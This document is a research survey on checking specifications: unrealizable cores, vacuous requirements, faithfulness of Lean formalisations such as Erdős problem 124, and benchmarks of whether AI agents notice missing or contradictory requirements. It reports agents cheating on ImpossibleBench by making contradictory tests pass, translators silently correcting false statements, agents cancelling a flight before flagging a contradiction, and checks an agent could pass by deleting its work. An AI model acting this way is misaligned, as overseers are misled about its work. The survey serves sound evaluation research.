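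Maoz and Shalom's method for finding one core, QuickCore, removes as many "infinitely often" guarantees as it can before trying the others, because these guarantees make each realizability check slow. They compared it with delta debugging, which tries to delete whole blocks of requirements at once. Earlier work had found delta debugging almost always much faster than deleting requirements one by one. They tested both methods on 40 unrealizable specifications that third-year students had written for Lego robots and 30 hardware specifications that other researchers had deliberately made unrealizable.

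QuickCore's advantage over delta debugging grew with the difficulty of the problem. On problems that took delta debugging 10 to 100 seconds, QuickCore needed about 6% of that time for the larger set of student specifications and 30% for the hardware specifications. On problems that took delta debugging more than 100 seconds, the figures were 1.5% and 20%. QuickCore was often slower on problems that delta debugging solved in under a tenth of a second, where the difference hardly matters. At the median, it made only 11% to 20% fewer realizability checks, so most of the time saved probably came from making each check faster.

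The cores were small enough to be useful, averaging about five guarantees, or just under a fifth of a typical student specification. But 28 of the 40 student specifications had more than one core, and five had at least 50. A second method, Punch, found all the cores within ten minutes for 36 of the 40, but for only five or six of the 30 hardware specifications, depending on the version. Maoz and Shalom did not test whether seeing the cores helps engineers repair specifications faster, and an engineer who receives 50 cores may not know where to start.

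### Requirements that hold for uninteresting reasons

A realizable specification can still be too easy to satisfy. The requirement G(r₁ → F g₁) holds if program 1 never sends a request, even if the arbiter cannot grant one. Such a requirement is said to hold vacuously. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant gave the first formal definition in 1994, for requirements of the form "if p, then q" in systems where p can never occur. Later definitions also cover requirements with any part that makes no difference to whether they hold. A checker can test for vacuity by checking whether p can ever occur, or by replacing part of the requirement with something arbitrary and checking whether the result still holds.

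These tests need a system to examine, but one version needs only the specification. Part of a specification is inherently vacuous if it has no effect on which systems satisfy the whole. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes this as a common consequence of mistakes. If a user limits the total price to $450 and also to $600, the second limit is redundant. It may be harmless, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

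Even when every requirement matters, a system can satisfy them all without behaving as intended. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe a second version of the arbiter, which must answer every request and never grant access to both programs at once. An arbiter that ignores the requests and alternates between g₁ and g₂ satisfies this specification. They suggest changing the requirement to G(r₁ ↔ F g₁), where ↔ means "if and only if". Taken literally, this is unrealizable. Any step without a request from program 1 rules out all later grants to that program, so if program 1 then sends a request, the arbiter can't grant it as required. The mistake is easy to make, but a realizability checker would catch it.

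A system may also satisfy its specification by making the environment break its assumptions. A specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold" is true whenever an assumption is false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example in which a standard tool designed a strategy for a robot in a small maze. The robot had to keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that a second robot would keep visiting the other two. The tool's strategy parked the first robot in one of the second robot's corners forever. The second robot could no longer reach that corner, so the assumption failed and the first robot didn't have to go anywhere. Majumdar and colleagues devised an algorithm that excludes such strategies by requiring that the environment always be able to meet its long-run assumptions. In the worst case, the computation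 it needs grows at the same rate as for ordinary GR(1) checking.

Checks on the work of AI agents can be vacuous in much the same way. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined 57 automated workflows from their own catalogue and found 47 checks that passed when what they were supposed to check was missing. An agent could pass such a check by deleting its work. One check was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it looked only for citations to publications on its reference list, so it accepted an invented case from an unlisted publication. All of these checks had passed review.

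### When the specification passes every check

Kress-Gazit and Torfah point out that completeness has no formal definition of this kind, because it depends on what the user wants. A program can report which of a system's choices the specification leaves open, for example by changing an output and testing whether any requirement fails, but it can't determine whether the user would care about the change.

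Such a check also cannot show whether the writer resolved an ambiguity correctly. One of Shashank's tests concerned a gift card with a maximum balance of $500. The program had to add a $5 bonus to any load of $100 or more, and refuse a load that would take the card over the maximum. Read literally, these rules require an empty card to accept a load of $495.01, but the bonus then takes the balance to $500.01. Two language models that wrote formal readings removed this contradiction by counting the bonus as part of the load, and so did three that wrote programs. The system had flagged the wording of the maximum-balance rule as ambiguous, so it left that rule for the shop's owner to decide. But it certified that all three programs obeyed the separate rule about accepting loads, although they refused a load that the literal reading required them to accept. Counting the bonus may be the more sensible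 policy, but the owner had not chosen it, and the system did not flag that the rule about accepting loads depended on the same choice.

Translating a specification from ordinary language into logic can change its meaning, which limits the value of any proof about the formal version. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) observes that translating rules for the behaviour of AI models into logic tends to lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must". *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studies formal specifications written by language models and identifies the faithfulness of the translation as the main bottleneck.

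## Checking that a formal statement says what was meant

Mathematics is a good field for measuring how often translation into logic changes the meaning, because computers can already check whether a proof is correct. A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Lean, the proof assistant used for all the measurements below, checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if it has a gap. It can't check whether the theorem is the one somebody intended, because that person's intention isn't written in Lean.

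Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with a standard theorem: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1.) They give three Lean versions for a compact set K and a continuous function f:

- Version A: if K is not empty, there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x).
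- Version B: the same, without the condition that K is not empty.
- Version C: if K is not empty, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

Lean accepts all three as well formed. Version B is false, because an empty set has no point where f could attain a maximum. Version C is true but trivial, since x can be y, so an AI system could prove it correctly without proving the intended theorem. Only version A is what a mathematician would mean, although the English sentence, like version B, omits the condition that K is nonempty.

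### Erdős problem 124

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

Problem 124 is about sums of powers. Take some different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, such that

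1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

*Open-access mathematical research insights* gives two versions of a question about sets of numbers such as 3, 4 and 7. These three qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1, where each denominator is one less than the corresponding number. Each number has a list of its powers, and the question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. In the easy version, each list starts with the zeroth power, which is 1. In the hard version, the lists start at the kth power, for any k of 1 or more, and the chosen numbers must have no common factor.

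The easy version follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. For 3, 4 and 7, merging the lists in order of size gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Under the criterion, every positive integer is a sum of entries if the first entry is 1 and no entry exceeds the total of all earlier entries by more than 1. If the next entry is x, the earlier powers of each number d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). By the condition above, these totals add up to at least x − 1 across all the chosen numbers, so the criterion is met.

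This argument fails for the hard version because the merged list no longer starts with 1. With 3, 4 and 7 and k = 1, for example, no sum equals 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8, and the question is whether such gaps eventually stop. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li conjectured in a 1996 paper that they do, and proved it for 3, 4 and 7. The hard version needs the condition about common factors because if all the chosen numbers were multiples of 3, every sum would be too.

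Erdős also stated the problem in two collections published in 1997, where the condition is missing. The hard version is false without that condition, so the 1997 wording makes sense only if the lists start at 1, which is the easy version.

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran the problem through Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. It proved the easy version within hours. Harmonic's co-founder announced that mathematical superintelligence was getting closer "by the minute". Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Alexeev as believing that the Lean statement faithfully formalised the conjecture on Bloom's website, or something stronger.

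People found the difference by going back to Erdős's papers. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that someone who knew the problem would first have to confirm that the statement was right. About two and a half hours later, Bloom posted there that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked, but that the 1996 paper asked a harder one, which the proof didn't seem to address. Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the hard version in 1997 and miswritten it. On the other hand, if Erdős had known the easy argument, it was odd that the 1996 paper didn't mention it. Erdős died in 1996, so he couldn't be asked which version he meant.

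Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved a version of the problem, but not the one in the 1996 paper. The mathematician Terence Tao counted it among problems that are unexpectedly easy because their description has a technical flaw. Formal Conjectures, a collection of Lean statements published by Google DeepMind, now has separate entries for the two versions. The entry for the hard version requires k to be nonzero and the numbers to have no common factor.

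### How common the errors are

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) report in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* that Formal Conjectures contained 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026, and that its maintainers had by then accepted 511 corrections of wrongly formalised statements. That is about one correction for every seven statements, but it isn't an error rate, because some statements may have needed several corrections and others may contain undiscovered errors.

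Their own dataset gives a better estimate. Over ten months, the team translated the main theorems of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, into Lean by hand and reviewed each translation in depth. AI models then audited every statement three times: first Claude Fable 5, then GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again. The prompt told the models to compare the Lean file with the paper and look for subtle errors, for example by testing definitions on special cases. It also encouraged them to look for an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof, which would suggest that the statement was wrong. The team reviewed the findings, with these results:

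- For 32 papers, the audits found nothing of mathematical significance.
- For 11 papers, the team had made a mistake in the formalisation.
- For 7 papers, the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false without it.

So 22% of the statements were wrong after experts had written and reviewed them. The error rate for research mathematics in general may well be higher, because the team started with the theorems that were easiest to state. For 36 of the 50, Lean's standard library already contained all the necessary definitions.

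Most of the assumptions missing from the papers were trivial conditions that readers supply without noticing but that must be stated in Lean. One theorem about random polynomials is false for n = 2 and needs the condition n ≥ 3. Another has a bound involving the logarithm of a size ℓ. If ℓ = 1, the logarithm is 0, and the theorem would imply that a positive number is at most zero.

If the formalisation is wrong, someone can correct it to match the paper, but if the paper itself is wrong, an exact translation reproduces a false theorem. Browning and colleagues therefore changed such statements to match what the authors had presumably meant, and asked the authors when this was unclear. A correct paper may also rely on a convention. Its authors may write "solution" of a differential equation or "Fourier transform", for instance, without specifying which of several definitions they are using.

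By October 2026, AI systems had produced accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. A proof is some evidence that a statement is right, since it rules out errors that would make the statement false, as in version B, but not errors that make it trivial, as in version C.

### Translating back and testing consequences

One automatic check is to have a language model translate the Lean statement back into English and compare the result with the original. A simpler one is to show a model both statements and ask whether they match. Mohammad and Sheikh tested these checks on more than 2,000 pairs of English and Lean statements. They had introduced errors into many of the Lean statements using fixed rules, such as swapping "for every" and "there is" or dropping a condition. With about 3% false alarms, translating back found 58.9% of the errors and direct comparison by a model found 63.3%. A third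 check, which flagged any statement that a prover couldn't prove in the time available, found only 41.2%.

They also devised a check based on consequences, which works as follows:

1. A language model reads the English theorem and writes test statements. It predicts which of them should follow from the theorem or imply it, and which should not.
2. Another model translates the test statements into Lean, and the checker discards any that are not well formed.
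3. For each test statement, Lean spends up to 30 seconds trying to establish how it is related to the formal theorem.
4. The checker flags the formal theorem if too many results differ from the predictions.

It is important to check both that a formal theorem has the intended consequences and that it follows from the statements that should imply it. A theorem that is stronger than intended can pass the first check because it still has all the intended consequences, and one that is weaker can pass the second because it still follows from everything that implies the intended theorem.

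This check found 89.6% of the errors with 3.0% false alarms. The detection rate probably overstates how well the check works, because the test statements target the same kinds of error that the rules produce. A second experiment used 384 translations by an AI system, some of which contained the system's own errors. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the check scored 0.77 against the experts' verdicts and the language-model judge scored 0.58. Two experts scored 0.81 against each other.

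However, the method has a logical weakness. In standard logic, "if F, then P" is true whenever P is true. Versions A and C are both theorems, so each implies the other, and C would count as a faithful translation under Mohammad and Sheikh's definition. A perfect prover with unlimited time would find no difference between them. The check can separate two theorems only because its prover stops after 30 seconds, so in practice it tests whether one statement follows easily from another. This time limit also caused 63% of the check's false alarms in the second experiment.

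One of Mohammad and Sheikh's examples is also more worrying than they suggest, because the check passed a false statement. The English theorem is that a homomorphism (a structure-preserving map) between groups never sends two different elements to the same element if it sends only the identity to the identity. The Lean version was about monoids, which are like groups except that their elements need not have inverses. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the difference as one of convention, but the theorem is false for monoids. For example, mapping each pair of natural numbers to its sum preserves addition and sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. A separate comparison of the kinds of object in the two statements did flag the difference.

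### Proving two different answers

If a problem has only one answer, a formal version that allows two must be wrong. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base a test on this in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*. An AI system translates the problem together with a proposed answer, and the checker replaces that answer with a blank. A prover then fills the blank with various answers and tries to prove each resulting statement.

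In one example, 12 candies are shared among some children, each child gets 4, and the question is how many children there are. The formal version omitted the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12. Lean accepted a proof for the correct answer, 3, but also a proof for 6, which exposed the error.

Lin and colleagues tried this on competition and textbook problems translated by three openly available systems. Lean accepted at least one answer for 46% of the statements, and the test flagged 5.4% of all statements, so at least about 12% of the statements with a provable answer were wrong. The test flagged 1.8% of the problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger translator.

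These percentages are shares of all statements, and the number of wrong statements the test missed is unknown. The test can't detect a mistranslation that happens to allow only one answer, and the prover may fail to find a second answer. False alarms should be very rare, provided the problem really has a single answer. Two language models judged 225 flagged statements, and both called 187 of them wrong and 17 correct. Both reversed their verdicts on the 17 after being told that Lean had accepted proofs of two different answers. The reversals add little, since the two proofs were already better evidence than either model's opinion.

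### Proving the negation

A prover can also try to disprove a formal statement. If the original is known to be true, a disproof means that the translation introduced an error. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to false originals, which a good translator should turn into false formal statements.

One study used 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that human experts had found free of errors. A language model subtly changed each step to make it false, and eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean. A prover then tried to prove each translation and its negation. Three language models classified 97.8% of the changes as successful, so few of the apparent translation failures should be false alarms.

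Error induction occurs when translation turns a true statement into a false formal one. One step stated that the three solutions a, b and c of x³ + 3x − 1 = 0 satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 3. The translator Herald kept the condition abc = 1 but omitted the equation. The prover refuted the formal statement with the numbers 1, −1 and −1, whose cubes add up to −1, not 3.

In silent correction, a translator turns a false original into a true formal statement. When the altered step was 2 × 54 = 118, a translator called StepFun wrote 108 instead. Other cases were harder to notice. One altered step began with a real number x such that 3ˣ = 5 and drew a false conclusion, but a translator called Kimina made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies that equation, so the formal statement was vacuously true.

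Silent correction is harmful when the translation is meant to help find mistakes in an AI system's reasoning, because it removes the mistakes before Lean can catch them. All four specialised translators did it often. Goedel, the best of them at translating true steps, also silently corrected the most on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think silent correction is a side effect of training the systems to produce provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it much less. But their prompt told them not to correct errors and gave examples of false statements translated exactly, so the instructions may explain part of the difference.

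Browning and colleagues also corrected false statements, but they listed the changes and consulted authors about doubtful cases. A user can disagree with a correction only if the translator reports it.

### What the checks compare, and what they miss

| Check | What it compares the formal statement with | Measured result | Example of an error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating back | the English text | 58.9% of errors found, 3% false alarms | a missing condition that the model supplies when it translates back |
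| Language-model judge | the English text | 63.3% found, 3% false alarms | a small change that the model overlooks |
| Consequences in both directions | a model's predictions from the English text | 89.6% found, 3% false alarms | groups replaced by monoids |
| Two different answers | the fact that the problem has one answer | 5.4% of statements flagged; share of errors found unknown | a wrong statement with only one provable answer |
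| Proving the negation | the known truth or falsehood of the original | varies by translator; about 2% of altered steps may still have been true | a true theorem replaced by a different true theorem |

In an extreme case of the last kind of error, Cornish and colleagues point out, a translator could turn every true step into 0 = 0 and every false step into 0 = 1. It would get a perfect score on their benchmark while discarding the content of every step. The test also helps little with a new conjecture, since nobody knows in advance whether the conjecture should be provable.

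All five checks take the original problem as given. They can reveal a mistake in it if the mistake makes a supposedly true theorem false, as with the missing assumptions in the *Annals* papers. The 1997 wording of Problem 124, however, produces a true theorem. The Lean statement matched the text on the website, so a check that compared the two should have passed it. Bloom found the discrepancy by comparing that text with another paper. The short proof was a reason to look more closely, but it didn't prove that the wording was wrong, since a problem can also stay open for decades if nobody seriously tries to solve it.

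Even when people notice that a problem is badly stated, they may have no definitive version to replace it with. The original wording of Erdős problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others, allowed what Tao calls unwanted "trivial" solutions. The website's community worked out what Erdős had probably meant, and in January 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve that version. Tao described the problem as solved in the spirit the community had reconstructed. Lean could certify the proof, but the community still had to judge what Erdős had meant.

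## Detecting gaps and impossible demands in ordinary-language requests

Most people who give a task to an AI system never write a formal version of it. The system works from the words of the request, its general knowledge and whatever it can find out with its tools. A language model can still check such a request for gaps and impossible demands, but the result is a judgment rather than a proof.

### Four ways to test a request

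The model can list the inputs that the task needs and compare them with what the request supplies. For the hotel request, this comparison would show that the dates are missing. The test misses any needed input that the model leaves off the list. It also flags missing inputs that make no difference, such as the user's bed preference when every available room has a double.

Another test is to produce several solutions independently and compare them. If one solution books a room for $420 in total and another books one for $570, they probably reflect different readings of the $450 limit. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used a similar check in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* when they built a set of incomplete maths problems. A model that judged a problem incomplete had to give at least two different readings with possible solutions. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, suggests comparing success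 criteria instead. If two experts each write a test from the same description, anyone who passes one test should also pass the other.

Comparing samples misses a gap when they all rest on the same assumption, which is likely if they come from the same model. Samples can also differ in harmless ways, such as which of two identical rooms to book.

The model can also look for contradictions within the request and between the request and any attached tests or documents. It may miss a conflict that only a calculation would reveal. It may also resolve a conflict without mentioning it, as the language-model judge did with Shashank's product-launch email.

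Finally, an agent can explore its environment to learn whether the goal is achievable. This can reveal problems that the request doesn't mention, such as a fully booked hotel or a missing file. But an agent may fail to find something because it searched poorly, and exploring can do damage. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to cancel a flight and rebook, but gave contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction. They would have avoided this by looking things up before changing anything.

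All four tests can miss a distinction that the model's representation of the task omits. *Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks* (2026) calls this defect contextual insufficiency. If a user needs a step-free route and the model considers only distance and price, every sample may recommend the same hotel even though reaching it requires climbing stairs.

### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested whether models notice that a maths question lacks information. They prepared four sets of questions:

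- 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b);
- 300 story problems that ended with the question from a different story, so that one about cookies asked how many pencils someone had;
- 582 school problems from which they had deleted one number;
- 58 competition problems from which they had deleted one necessary condition.

A model succeeded if it identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. The table gives results for the school problems. GPT-4o is an ordinary language model, and the other three are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

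| Model | Declined or asked | Average length with the number deleted | Average length for the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 tokens | 212 tokens |
| o1 | 55.7% | 838 tokens | 348 tokens |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1,516 tokens | 384 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 tokens | 1,226 tokens |

The reasoning models typically wrote two to four times as much when the number was missing, and most of them still gave an answer. When the whole question was "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 spent several minutes and answered 2. The fault probably lies in how developers trained particular models, because o1 did better on the school problems than all five ordinary models, though Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack critical thinking. In a further experiment that also points to training, a small ordinary model wrote longer answers and declined less often after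 fine-tuning on only 50 of DeepSeek-R1's answers to the formula questions.

Many of the models had expressed doubt about the defective questions while reasoning. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to find these doubts. On the school problems, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the question was solvable in 95.5% of cases, on average at about the second step, but it declined to answer in only 16.5%. The 95.5% covers only defective questions, and a model that expressed doubt about every question would score 100%, so the figure doesn't measure how well DeepSeek-R1 tells defective questions from sound ones.

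Some of the failures may occur because models treat every input as a problem to solve. Huang, Qin and colleagues tested five reasoning models from 2025 on 1,311 incomplete problems. The models asked for information about 25% of the time when given only the problem, and about 50% when the prompt invited questions. Some problems contained no question, only a statement such as "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute." DeepSeek-R1 asked for clarification of these only 3% to 4% of the time when the prompt didn't invite questions.

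### Newer models and attempts to train them

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with too little information. After reinforcement learning on such questions, a version of Qwen3 abstained in 63.6% of cases, up from 21.1%. It recognised that information was missing in 77.8% of cases, so it still sometimes noticed a gap and answered anyway.

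The proposed remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, requires the model to examine the information it has and commit to "answerable" or "unanswerable" before solving. If it chooses "unanswerable", it must stop. The main part of the training reward is +1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention, 0 for a wrong answer or for answering a defective question, and −1 for abstaining on a sound question. Needless abstention therefore scores lower than a wrong answer. The trained models abstained almost every time they detected a gap, but this doesn't help when they fail to detect one.

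Deleting a premise from a textbook problem may produce gaps unlike the ones people leave by accident. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked models to diagnose the flaws in 99 problems that reviewers had rejected from a benchmark of advanced mathematics because they were contradictory, lacked assumptions or had no unique answer. GLM-5 did best at 49.5%, followed by several models between 41% and 44%, while Claude Opus 4.5 managed 26.6%. Skill at solving sound problems was a poor predictor of skill at diagnosing flawed ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30.4% of the benchmark's hardest sound problems and diagnosed 41.4% of the flawed ones, while GLM-5 solved only 9.6% of the hardest sound problems.

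GLM-5 found the flaw in at least one of three attempts on 73.7% of the problems. Repeated attempts can therefore uncover more flaws, but they also give a model more chances to reject a sound problem.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that all the reasoning models it tested were worse than people at abstaining. The models were openly available and had at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems.

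A model can respond well to a gap without declining to answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) distinguishes five responses: silently inventing the missing information, stating an assumption, abstaining, giving a conditional answer and asking. If a user has a living room 6 metres long and wants to know how many 60-centimetre tiles to buy, a model that doesn't know the width can still say that the user needs ten tiles for every 60 centimetres of width. This conditional answer is more helpful than a refusal, and it also shows the user that the width is missing.

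### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks so that no program could both follow the written instructions and pass. One version changed a single expected result, for example from 4 to 5, and the other kept the correct test and added a contradictory one. The main prompt told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and any pass counted as cheating.

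When one expected test result was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of tasks from LiveCodeBench, which uses short programming problems. When SWE-bench tasks had contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of them and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. With contradictory tests in LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest. The loosest prompt included instructions to follow the specification and to pass every test, without giving either priority, so the high rates partly reflect that ambiguity. In SWE-bench, letting agents refer the task to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

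A low cheating rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has noticed the contradiction, because an agent that keeps trying honest solutions until it runs out of attempts also has a cheating rate of zero.

### Which defects agents recognise

Liu and colleagues measured recognition more directly and with newer models. They built 263 pairs of tasks for tool-using agents, each pair consisting of a sound version and a version with one defect. An agent passes a pair only if it carries out the sound version and either declines the defective one or asks about it, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%.

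| Defect | Pairs passed, average of the 17 models |
|---|---|
| The agent lacks a necessary tool | 67% |
| A tool fails during the task | 56% |
| The request omits a required value | 51% |
| The requested action is ambiguous | 39% |
| The constraints contradict each other | 33% |
| The agent finds conflicting evidence | 28% |

Agents scored low on contradictions because they declined only 41% of the contradictory tasks, though they completed 90% of the sound tasks in that group.

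Agents recognised missing values more often than ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) predicts the opposite, and the agents in *SLR-Eval* were worst at spotting omissions. A likely explanation for the difference is that software tools usually list their required inputs, which makes a missing value easy to notice, whereas a design proposal has no such list.

Here too, systems sometimes noticed a defect without acting on it. When the defect appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures occurred after a tool had returned the decisive information.

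### Data tasks with an unclear goal

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that build predictive models from data. The researchers made the prediction target unclear in 51 tasks. One of these tasks was originally to predict hourly bicycle rentals. They renamed the "count" column "val_1", added an invented column called "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and asked for a prediction of the "value". None of six methods for guessing the right column did reliably better than chance across the tasks.

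In another 61 tasks, they removed the explanation of how predictions would be scored. For example, an agent recognising cacti in aerial photographs could no longer determine whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

Five agents submitted predictions for a wrong target in 39% to 63% of runs, roughly what guessing would produce, so this rate is weak evidence about their ability. Their final answers are more informative, since at most 4% presented the choice as an assumption that the user could correct. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly acknowledged the ambiguity in its reasoning or code in 64% of runs, but never invited the user to correct its choice. In the bicycle task, it assumed the two columns were casual and registered riders and predicted their sum. The original data had columns with those names, so the agent's background knowledge probably made the wrong guess more convincing.

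When the scoring rule was missing, four of the five agents never showed any sign of noticing. In 16% to 62% of runs, agents either optimised for the wrong rule or submitted something trivial, such as the same prediction for every case.

### Showing that a task can be done

To measure whether agents abstain at the right times, researchers need to know which tasks are possible. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, establish this for their feasible tasks in three steps:

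1. They write rules for checking the result before anyone attempts the task.
2. A separate AI system attempts the task in a fresh copy of the environment, using only the instructions and tools that the tested agent will have.
3. They replay the successful run from the start, and confirm that the rules accept its result and reject wrong or incomplete ones.

The successful run is a solvability witness, meaning it shows that the task can be done. A reference solution that relies on hidden knowledge doesn't show this. Bercovich gives the example of an encryption task whose reference solution includes the key. That solution proves only that someone with the key can read the message, and the agent may have no way of finding the key. For a task that requires a diagnosis, Bercovich wants the reference solution to investigate the system before fixing anything.

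Even a valid witness doesn't show that a task has only one reading. In the bicycle task, an agent without hidden knowledge could produce a successful run by guessing the right column. Luo and colleagues therefore review the wording separately.

As in planning, a failed attempt doesn't prove that a task is infeasible. Luo and colleagues change one condition in the environment, look for other permitted ways to complete the task, and check that undoing the change makes the task possible again. In one example, a team must postpone outdoor work if the temperature reaches 95°F, the chance of rain exceeds 40%, or the wind may exceed 20 miles per hour. The forecast is 93°F with no chance of rain and light wind, so the work can go ahead. In the infeasible version, no tool can supply the chance of rain. The agent should report the rest of the forecast and leave the decision open. If the forecast were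 96°F, the missing chance of rain wouldn't matter, since the team would have to postpone anyway.

HERA uses such pairs to improve an agent's harness while leaving its language model unchanged. An AI system studies the agent's failures and revises the harness, for example by adding a step that checks all the constraints together before an important action. It also creates new tasks aimed at the remaining weaknesses. After six rounds, Luo and colleagues tested the result on 60 new pairs with the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

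| Method | Abstained on infeasible tasks | Completed feasible tasks | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 61.7% | 68.3% | 48.3% |
| Original harness with a prompt about abstaining | 68.3% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| New tasks based only on the original harness's failures | 78.3% | 75.0% | 73.3% |
| HERA | 83.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% |

HERA clearly improved on the original harness. The case for continually updating the tasks is weaker, since the simpler method in the third row got two more pairs right. The new harness also raised abstention in 19 other models by an average of 15.3 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, rising from 81.7% to 91.7%. The new harness roughly doubled the typical cost of running a model. All the infeasible tasks came from changes to the environment, so these results don't show whether the harness would help with ambiguous wording.

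### Missed defects and false alarms

A system can catch every defect by objecting to every request, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. False alarms were rare in several of these experiments. The models in Fan and colleagues' table declined at most 1.4% of the original school problems. With HERA's final harness, 19 of the 20 models each wrongly declined at most one of the 60 feasible tasks. The exception, Mistral Large 3, wrongly declined 15%.

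The balance was much worse when Stoisser and colleagues let agents ask one question before starting. One prompt simply allowed a question, while a stricter one told agents to ask only if they couldn't otherwise solve the task and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions.

| Agent and missing information | Simple prompt: asked on unclear / complete tasks | Stricter prompt: asked on unclear / complete tasks |
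|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, target | 98% / 51% | 94% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, scoring rule | 100% / 33% | 70% / 0% |
| GPT-5.4, target | 94% / 65% | 33% / 4% |
| GPT-5.4, scoring rule | 100% / 87% | 0% / 0% |

When scoring rules were missing, the stricter prompt changed GPT-5.4 from asking about nearly everything to never asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at telling unclear tasks from complete ones, so models can do this well, at least for this kind of gap.

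Which prompt is better also depends on how common defects are. Suppose 10 of every 100 requests lack a scoring rule. With the simple prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro would catch all 10 and ask about 30 unnecessary questions. With the stricter one, it would catch 7 and ask no unnecessary questions. The simple prompt is then worthwhile only if a missed gap does more harm than about ten unnecessary questions. That may well be true before a day-long training run, but probably not for a quick chart. If only one request in 100 had the gap, a miss would have to do more harm than about 100 unnecessary questions.

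## Changing the representation while keeping the task the same

People reformulate a task to make its solutions easier to find. A change counts as a reformulation only if it leaves those solutions the same, which can depend on facts that are easy to overlook. Rewriting the hotel limit of $450 a night as $1,350 for a three-night stay is a reformulation only if each hotel charges the same price every night. A hotel that charges $500, $400 and $400 meets the total limit but breaks the nightly one. If such a hotel is on the list, the rewrite changes the solutions and is a repair instead.

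### Missionaries and cannibals

In the classic study of reformulation, *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968), the computer scientist Saul Amarel reformulated a river-crossing puzzle five times. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. The cannibals will eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank or in the boat. The shortest solution takes 11 crossings.

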